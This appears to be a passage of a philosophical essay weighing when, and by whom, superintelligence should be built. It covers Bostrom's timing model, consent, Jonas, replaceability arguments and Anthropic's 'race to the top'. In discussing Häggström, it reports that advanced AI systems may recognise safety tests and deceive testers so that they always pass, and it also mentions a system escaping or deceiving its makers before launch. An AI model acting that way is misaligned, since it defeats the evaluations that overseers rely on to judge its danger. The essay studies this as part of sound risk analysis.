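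It would be reasonable to first push current models and narrow tools as far as they will go on the diseases that kill the most people, while continuing to work on how to control something stronger. Governments could fund both. If Alzheimer's disease still resists after that, the case for building a more powerful system will be much stronger than it is now, though people will have died of the disease in the meantime whom such a system might have saved.

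## How much risk the benefits would justify

People who die of Alzheimer's disease while researchers study how to control AI have a complaint against delay, and people whom a rushed superintelligence would kill have a complaint against haste. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about human extinction, tries to weigh these complaints numerically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine changes radically. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe.

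The comparison uses a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. An impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist later, leads to very different conclusions.

### Where 97 percent comes from

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Superintelligence might cure aging, so that everybody faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that rate forever would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

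(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means when *x* is below about 97 percent. More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The limit stays high under more modest assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent, and if life also became twice as good, 67 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects estimates of the danger. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Amodei put it at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more. Most of these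 figures also count disasters that would leave survivors, so they probably overstate the risk that matters in Bostrom's formula. Even so, Bengio's and Amodei's estimates are below 33 percent.

But the formula compares launching now with never launching, which few people want. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. The harder question is whether to launch now or after another year of safety work.

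### When another year is worth waiting for

Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people will die in the next year. A launch today would have an 80 percent chance of saving them, so waiting a year would lose about 50 million expected lives. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so waiting is worthwhile if a year's work lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 points.

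The same rule follows from Bostrom's equations. If *P*(*t*) is the risk of launching at time *t*, the expected number of years a person has left is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years after it, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment when waiting stops paying:

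−*P*′ = *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

If success nearly eliminates aging, the last term is tiny, and people should wait as long as the yearly fall in risk exceeds the background death rate times the chance of success.

In Bostrom's own models, waiting is justified only if risk falls much faster, by about 2 percentage points a year when the risk is 20 percent. The models use a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but gets the timing of deaths wrong. That rate would mean 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the number implied by Bostrom's daily figure. The real rate is lower because the world's population is fairly young and most people die old.

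If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, to 18 percent and then 16.2, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date eight months away. Using the actual death rate moves that date to about eleven years away, or perhaps nine after a rough allowance for the aging of today's population. By then the risk would have fallen to between 6 and 8 percent.

If one of the extra years Amodei wants for alignment work cut the risk from 20 percent to 15 percent, waiting that year would save 400 million expected lives and lose about 50 million. So even on the view of ethics most favorable to speed, the case for hurrying depends on waiting doing very little to reduce the risk. Nobody knows how fast the risk is falling, or whether it is falling at all.

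The table shows some of Bostrom's results, calculated with his death rate, for cases where launching today would carry a 20 or 50 percent risk. The columns marked "3%" give less weight to years further in the future.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of itself | 20% risk | 20% risk, 3% | 50% risk | 50% risk, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 29 years |
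| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Bostrom's model favors the longest waits when progress in reducing the risk is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, an early launch is better because waiting would barely reduce the risk, and if it is very fast, the work is done after a short wait. Without discounting, the model favors launching at once even at a 95 percent risk if the risk will never fall, since a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 a person would otherwise expect.

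That result depends entirely on how many years of life are gained. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported in November that Bostrom still puts the gain at 1,200 to 1,400 years, and described the estimate as theoretical. Bostrom can answer that a gain of 20 years would still justify a 33 percent risk. But that answer assumes a choice between launching now and never launching, and a smaller gain also means that less is lost by waiting. With a gain of 20 years, a 20 percent risk and Bostrom's death rate, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk falls by more than a third of a percentage point a year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the smaller gain lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost eleven years.

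The model also has only two outcomes, success and everyone's death. A launch could leave most people alive under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, which might be worse than dying. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that the model could overstate the danger, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as this year. The prize of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years in present value, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, so nobody in the table should ever launch at a 50 percent risk that isn't falling. In Bostrom's model, the discount rate represents only impatience, because the death rates already include the chance of dying first.

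*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) separates two reasons for impatience that economists often merge, a person's own mortality and the extinction of humanity. People who care about others can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. In the paper's model, people who believe extinction is likely have less reason to invest in preventing it, because they expect less of a future to protect.

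Discounting lowers the acceptable risk, but a higher quality of life after a successful launch would raise it again. If life were twice as good, the limit at a 3 percent discount rate would rise from 44 percent to about 72 percent. If life were far better still, discounting would become a reason to hurry, since every year of delay would be a year without that better life.

Caution favors waiting, but less than one might expect. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by giving each extra year less value than the one before, using estimates from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but would accept a 40 percent chance of dying today in order to double their remaining years, which still seems reckless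 by most people's standards. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, success makes life twice as good, and the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. If the risk were 20 percent today, this person would launch in about a year, when it had fallen to 18 percent. If it were 50 percent today, they would wait about eight years and launch at 21 percent.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, had already asked how much extinction risk greater wealth would justify, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everybody, and society can switch it off at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore adds 0.1 of a year's consumption, while the risk of extinction is an expected loss of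 0.06. Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the gain and the loss are equal. That will eventually happen, because richer people gain less from buying more things and lose more by dying.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich but carry about a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off somewhat faster, as many economists think, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and the chance of extinction would be about 4 percent. This small difference in assumptions changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about eight.

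Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI reduces mortality as well as increasing wealth. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra possessions do, so a government that wanted superintelligence mainly for economic growth could not use Bostrom's high risk limits to justify it.

The best launch date also differs between people. The old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. One objection is that the young have more to lose and that a person who has lived seventy years has already had a full life. Bostrom thinks the idea of a full life appeals to people because of the frailty and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds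 would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would gamble their grandchildren's lives to extend them. Bostrom accepts that many might prefer a later date out of concern for their grandchildren, though he thinks that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out.

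### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom suggests moving quickly toward AGI and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully, because researchers will learn much more about safety once they have the actual system to study and can use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first four months or so after AGI exists, then at 25 percent for a year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI existed today with a 20 percent risk, the best pause would last about sixteen months and cut the risk roughly in half. If AGI were ten years away, with the risk falling by 5 percent of itself each year until then, the best plan would be to build it at once if possible, pause for the same sixteen months, and launch almost nine years sooner than expected.

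A late pause is plausibly worth more than an early one, and Amodei gave a similar reason for rejecting the pause some researchers demanded in 2023. But Bostrom chose the rates of 70 and 25 percent to illustrate the idea, and no experiment supports them. If researchers learned less during a late pause than he assumes, rushing to reach that stage would give up years of preparation for very little benefit.

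Bostrom also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a system still in the laboratory is safe. But a company that has built AGI will want to use it to write code and run experiments, and even studying the system means running it. If it could escape or deceive its makers during the pause before launch, the risk would begin as soon as it worked. He does consider that the months before launch might be more dangerous than usual, because weaker systems could help people make weapons, and finds that this makes the best pause shorter.

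In another model Bostrom adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five. The tests help because developers launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures, but they raise expected value by at most 4 percent. Bostrom's model assumes that the system isn't trying to pass. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disputes that assumption in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He argues that tests are nearly useless once a system can recognize them and deceive the testers, and he cites experiments suggesting that the leading systems were already close to that point. A deceptive system would pass every time, and in Bostrom's model developers would then launch it earlier.

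A medical breakthrough would change the schedule more than any of this. If doctors were going to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, about as many people would die during a fifty-year wait for superintelligence as would die now during a wait of less than ten years. This is another reason to find out how much existing models and narrow tools can do against aging, since success would allow more time to make stronger systems safe.

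### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*. He observed that the stars could support vast numbers of happy people, so every year of delay in settling space loses an enormous amount of value. He still put safety ahead of speed, because extinction would lose all of it. If humanity could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the total, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth in expectation. Reducing the risk by one point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

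On this view, people should keep waiting even if the risk from superintelligence falls extremely slowly, provided nothing else is likely to destroy humanity in the meantime. Other dangers limit how long they should wait. In a simple model the researcher Damon Binder worked out in 2021, one waits until the yearly improvement in safety equals the background risk of extinction. If that background risk were 0.1 percent a year, a 20 percent risk from AI would justify waiting as long as it fell by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. Counting only people alive today gives a threshold of 0.6 points.

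The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether speeding up progress in general is good at all. In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), he shows that the answer depends on whether progress also brings humanity's end closer. Suppose all progress moved forward a year, so that people lived this year as they would have lived next year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the Sun grows too hot, it loses a year at today's standard of living and gains one at the far higher standard of the end. If a year now is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 10, that is a gain of 9. If humanity instead ends on reaching a certain stage of progress, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses the year at today's standard and gains nothing, for a loss of 1. Economists often avoid the question by discounting the future. In a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of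 progress studies*, Ord says that this turns the case for progress into one "based on impatience".

The second case is more worrying for AI, because the danger comes from the technology itself and isn't tied to a fixed date. Reaching superintelligence a year earlier with the same understanding of it would bring the danger a year closer. Ord recommends advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. An extra year of progress in controlling AI would be good in either case.

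Someone who takes the person-affecting view can answer that nobody is harmed by never being born, so the loss of future generations is not a loss to anyone. This has some force, since most people don't think couples do wrong by having no children, however happy those children would have been. But suppose an otherwise harmless virus made everyone infertile, and people lived out their lives in comfort. On a strict person-affecting view that counts only well-being, there would be little to regret, yet most people would call it one of the worst things that could happen.

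A less strict version can explain that reaction. People alive today want humanity to continue, and a view that counts only existing people can still count what they want. Suppose the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone alive by some multiple *k* of those deaths, so that *k* is 0 for Bostrom's model. Each point of extinction risk is then 1 + *k* times as bad, and the fall in risk that justifies another year's wait drops from about 0.6 points to 0.6 / (1 + *k*). This threshold is 0.3 points if losing the future is as bad as losing everyone alive, and 0.06 points if it is nine times as bad. Even very little concern for the future makes waiting much more attractive, though people could reasonably disagree about the value of *k*.

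### A bet on everyone's behalf

A patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, but a few developers of superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including many who had refused. Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everybody in the car, although the driver, unlike the company head, asks the passengers.

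Scientists have imposed such a risk before. In the 1940s, some physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them found this very unlikely, but ended their report by recommending more work on the question. The test went ahead in July 1945 without anyone consulting the rest of the world.

Requiring consent is difficult when a technology affects everybody. A patient may refuse treatment, but Häggström concedes that giving each person on Earth a veto over new technology would stop nearly all of it. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections where the risks of AI were a central issue and voters understood them. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, he sets the standard at consent from a solid majority of the world's population and objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

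Bostrom's side can reply that nobody has asked dying people whether they agree to a delay, and that a majority of healthy voters could condemn a sick minority. This is a good reason to hear the dying and let them vote like everyone else, but dying during a delay isn't equivalent to being killed by a failed launch. People who wait die of diseases that nobody gave them, whereas people killed in a failed launch would die because others were rushing to a rescue, like the person in the path of Foot's jeep. A democratic vote wouldn't fully remove this objection, since a majority can't consent on behalf of a person who refuses, but it would be much better than leaving the decision to a few companies.

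A risk that is acceptable once can become unacceptable when repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested calling the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than half. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths per release, although Häggström doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is always the right way to decide.

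In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity as a whole. He allowed that people may gamble with their own lives, and that in an emergency a leader may even risk a nation's existence to save it from something worse. He based the limit on a duty to ensure that human beings continue to exist, rather than on the rights of future people, because he thought that people who don't exist have no rights. This duty, in his view, takes priority over any weighing of benefits. He also thought that preventing a great evil could sometimes justify risks that achieving a great good could not.

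Bostrom could object that every course of action risks humanity's existence to some degree. Even without AI, people could die out in a nuclear war or a pandemic, and superintelligence might prevent both. An absolute ban on any such risk would forbid pausing AI development as well as building superintelligence. Jonas's rule is more plausible if it forbids raising the risk of extinction for the sake of anything other than humanity's survival. It would then allow a government to build superintelligence if that really were the safest course for humanity, but not in order to cure diseases.

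Bostrom and Jonas disagree most deeply about whether everybody dying is the same as humanity dying. Bostrom reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title, saying that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. That is true of everyone now alive, but their children and grandchildren would outlive them, and Jonas considers that difference decisive.

In Bostrom's model, a 20 percent chance of killing everyone counts the same as killing a random 20 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. He says in a footnote that the probability of extinction could stand more generally for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. Almost nobody would accept the second plan, and the first is arguably worse, because it might leave no survivors. Bostrom has answered that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance, and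 that the second plan is also unfair to those who die. Both points are reasonable, but the model only adds up years of life, so it leaves both out. Its results therefore can't settle whether a launch would be permissible.

### A calculation and its readers

Häggström's harshest charge is that Bostrom's restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause". It lets Bostrom argue in striking language for moving fast, then tell critics that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström also doubts that the view reflects what people want. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent as absurd.

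Bostrom stated the limits of his analysis. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, he begins by warning that other important factors would affect which date is best all things considered, and he concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Working out what a single moral view implies is normal in philosophy. Bostrom had done the same for the impersonal view in 2003, and few people complained then that he was ignoring people who were dying.

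Still, these limits are easy to miss. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, introduced the paper under the headline claim that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Bostrom is partly responsible, because in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. He also bases his practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", on an analysis that leaves them out.

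Bostrom's paper gives people who count only the living a strong reason to want superintelligence eventually, but a reason to want it soon only if safety is improving slowly. It does not justify anyone launching superintelligence on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom adds that nobody controls the date, and that a badly designed pause could do harm by pushing the work underground or into the military, or by becoming a permanent ban. He treats the best date as if one careful planner could choose it, but the people now making the decision are competitors who worry about what the others will do.

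## The argument that someone worse will build it

The fear that a competitor will build AI badly has led several people to start building it themselves. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In general form, the argument is:

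1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not I take part.
2. I would build it more carefully than the people who would otherwise build it.
3. My taking part would not make it arrive much sooner.
4. So I may take part, or even should.

Someone who wishes nobody would build AI can still accept all three premises of the argument, which helps explain why some of the people most afraid of AI work at the companies making it. Premise 1 is true only if companies and governments fail to agree to hold back. But no person or company can make that agreement alone, so each can reasonably decide based on what the others seem likely to do.

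### George and the keener chemist

The usual test case for such arguments comes from Bernard Williams's critique of utilitarianism in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

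Williams thought utilitarians would find it obvious that George should accept, but that many others would doubt it. In his view, utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

The older chemist appeals to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) applies the idea to charity. If a doctor saves ten lives a week, and whoever would otherwise have had the job would have saved nine, the doctor's work saves one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. If the keen chemist would develop ten weapons and George would develop six, George prevents four by accepting the job, although he develops six himself.

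People seem to reason partly in this way when they assign blame. Experiments in *If not me, then who?* found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome if that person would have been harder to replace. This doesn't show that people are right to judge this way, and someone who is less responsible can still be partly responsible.

George's position is more like that of an engineer who takes a job at an existing AI company than that of someone who founds a new one. The weapons laboratory has one job to fill, so George keeps his rival out by taking it. A new AI company adds to the number of competitors, and it replaces the others only to the extent that it takes staff, money and chips they would have used, or finishes before them.

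George also does good by working less hard than his rival would. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another owner would have and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. A careful AI company can't do good this way, because if it falls far behind it will have little influence over the most powerful systems.

### When "it makes no difference" is false

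In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a weapons scientist with George's excuse. He observes that the excuse would also cover working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody will always be willing to do it. *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students from Pomona College, explains that Glover still thought an action isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. His objection was that people claim too easily that their actions make no difference.

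Even if someone else would take the job, taking it and refusing it may have different consequences. A scientist who refuses could do useful research instead. Taking the job makes weapons work more respectable to colleagues, whereas refusing on principle may make them think again and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Anyone who takes the job planning to work slowly must keep up a lie for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of their life. Glover thought these effects would often decide the matter, but that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do best to accept.

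Williams thought such effects hardly mattered for George, because nobody was watching him. They matter much more for the head of an AI company. If someone who has warned the public about AI raises billions of dollars to build it, investors and governments may conclude that the danger is tolerable, or that everyone has already decided to race. Glover calls effects that feed on themselves spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and even fewer buy it. Similarly, each new AI company can give the others another reason to hurry.

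Premise 3 concerns small contributions, and Glover also has an example about these. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each takes one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so next time each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl held a hundred beans, so the villagers go hungry again, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a company can't ignore its effect on the speed of AI development just because the effect is small.

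Some philosophers go further and blame people who make no difference at all. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs mattered much. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each deliberately took part in what they did together. Others argue that nobody can be an accomplice to a wrong without helping to cause it. But AI engineers would have trouble using this reply, because someone who could have been replaced can still help cause a wrong. If George takes the job, he will make weapons, even if someone else would have made them in his place.

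### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has published an unusually full version of the argument. Amodei describes its approach as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly. He makes the comparison the argument requires, since he thinks that by acting responsibly Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

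This goes beyond premise 2, because Anthropic hopes to make its rivals' AI safer as well as its own. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to adopt them too. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry.

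His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is the only source for it, and the practices that recruits notice may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

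Being ahead lets a company do more to raise its competitors' standards but also speeds up the field, which Amodei admits is the plan's main difficulty. He thinks Anthropic's record over six years justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The best public evidence concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies introduced similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute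 GovAI, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks and says they influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic went first and others followed, but its example wasn't the only reason. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish frameworks of this kind, and some might have done so without Anthropic's example. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company has become safer. The filters are better evidence, since they change what a model will do for a user.

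In its review, Anthropic acknowledges that part of its plan failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say that the risk was low, and the results were not enough to show that it was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out, and governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

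### Weighing care against speed

Suppose that without a certain careful company, whoever builds superintelligence first will run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The careful company would run a 10 percent risk, and has a 30 percent chance of being first. By joining, it lowers the overall risk by

0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3 percentage points

Now suppose that safety research lowers the risk by 4 points a year for everyone. If the company's presence brings superintelligence forward by six months, the world loses 2 points' worth of safety research, leaving a net gain of 1 point. If it brings superintelligence forward by a year, the world loses 4 points' worth, for a net loss of 1 point. The company reduces risk overall only if it brings superintelligence forward by less than nine months.

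The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| What else happens | Gain from joining, before the cost of speed | Net if AI comes six months sooner | Net if AI comes a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Rivals copy its safety work, and their risk falls to 18% | 4.4 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Rivals cut corners to keep up, and their risk rises to 25% | −0.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
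| The company is less careful than it thinks, and its risk is 17% | 0.9 | −1.1 | −3.1 |

A successful race to the top could offset the harm from a year of acceleration, but a race to the bottom would make joining harmful even if the company didn't speed up the field at all.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In Anthropic's favor, its staff and investors might otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google and sped them up. But a strong competitor gives the others a reason to spend more and release models sooner. Anthropic's success makes this worse, since a company hardly anyone noticed would have pushed its rivals very little. Comparing industry spending and release dates before and after Anthropic became a serious competitor would help, but the answer would be rough because so much else changed in those years.

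Even an acceleration described as "not much sooner" can also add substantial risk. On the figures above, each week of acceleration raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is about 6 million expected deaths, roughly five times as many as earlier cures could prevent even if they ended all deaths a week sooner.

### Every builder can say the same

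Altman and Musk used the argument against Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing about how to build AI safely. In 2023 Musk founded xAI, saying he would make an AI that was less likely to destroy humanity. Each founder had some reason to distrust the others, and there are now more companies in the race than when Altman wrote his email.

The argument can appeal to almost anyone with good intentions. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) argues that well-funded organizations whose goals are poorly aligned with human well-being are already pursuing general AI, so people with kinder intentions should not hold back too much. Van Belle counts purely profit-seeking companies among the threats, but their leaders could make the same argument against one another.

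*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) criticizes a similar excuse that companies might give for mistreating digital copies of human minds, which is that competitors would otherwise get ahead. If every company acts on this reasoning, they create the competition they each fear. Much of the justification would disappear if they all ignored it. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Merton described.

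Glover would answer that asking "what if everyone did that?" proves little. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he notes that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every chemist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified rival would otherwise take it, the same weapons would get made, so George gets the same answer as before. This is a good reply when one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's. But AI companies watch one another constantly, and several have already used the argument, so their critics don't need to imagine what would happen if everyone did.

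The argument also weakens each time somebody acts on it successfully. The first careful company to enter a field of careless ones may take the lead from one of them. The fourth is more likely to take it from one of the other three careful companies, so it improves safety very little while speeding up the field about as much as the first did. Anyone using the argument in 2026 has to show that they would be more careful than Anthropic and its rivals, not just more careful than Google was in 2015. This does not show that a single careful company should leave the race while its competitors carry on. It does give the companies a strong reason to seek an agreement, which is missed when each company's choice is considered separately.

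### Who judges how careful a builder is?

In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88 percent of the American participants rated themselves as safer than the typical driver in their group. AI executives have less evidence than drivers for judging how careful they are, since nobody has yet had the accident they are trying to avoid. The people who most overestimate their own care are the most likely to find the argument convincing and start a company, so the companies that exist are probably less careful on average than their founders believed.

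Money adds to the problem. Karpf grants that Amodei's worry is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Ben Goertzel (2026) thinks that people explain their own motives with stories that protect their self-image, and that in AI sincere worry has become tangled up with self-interest. Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, includes himself in this, but as a rival developer he also has an interest in discrediting Anthropic.

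A company's bias is a reason to have someone else check its work, but it doesn't show that the company is careless. Karpf doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei proposes could do this checking, because they would either earn Anthropic-sized salaries from people with a stake in the company or earn far less and soon apply for jobs there. He says bank supervisors can do their work because the law places them in banks and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators a company admits voluntarily are still better than none, since they can notice and report things outsiders can't see, but the company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

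Individual employees face a similar problem, which Carlsmith tries to deal with openly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, partly because he expects the AI landscape would be worse without it, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He lists ways the job might distort his judgment, including his colleagues' opinions, his salary and his shares. To guard against this, he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree, manage his finances so that he can leave, and keep writing publicly. MacAskill suggests that people who take controversial jobs to give their pay away should announce this widely, so that breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

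### Keeping one's hands clean

Williams's deeper point about George concerned integrity, the connection between people's actions and the commitments that make them who they are. If George opposes chemical weapons, he can't treat his reluctance to make them as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary, because that reluctance expresses what he believes is wrong. Glover compares this to the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him.

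Glover replies that such a person may be keeping their hands clean at other people's expense. He retells a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was giving a beggar an onion. An angel starts to pull her out with the onion, but when other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away because it is her onion. The onion breaks, and she falls back. Glover says we can admire people who refuse to do terrible things without concluding that they chose rightly.

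Friedrich Engels opposed capitalism, but he took a job he hated in a capitalist firm and used the money to support Marx's work. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have, because Engels did what his beliefs required. Similarly, if George opposes weapons because they kill people, taking the job might serve that belief.

Integrity is a much weaker objection to Amodei than to George, since Amodei wants AI to exist. It applies better to researchers who think nobody should be building superintelligence but join a company to make it less dangerous. Carlsmith is closer to their position, because he worries substantially more than most of Anthropic's leaders that AI will escape human control. He argues that even if a company does more harm than good, a safety researcher there may still do good. He is right that one employee's effects can differ from the whole company's,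 but the researcher should count everything the company gains by employing them, including the reassurance their name gives the public. Integrity also gives people a good reason to refuse such work even when accepting it might do slightly more good, and nobody should dismiss their refusal as squeamishness.

### When would the builder stop?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project to build the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort. That removed his reason for building the bomb, and he left. Hardly any of his colleagues did, even those who had shared that reason. Rotblat later wrote that many of them stayed because they were curious about the science, while others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan or worried about their careers.

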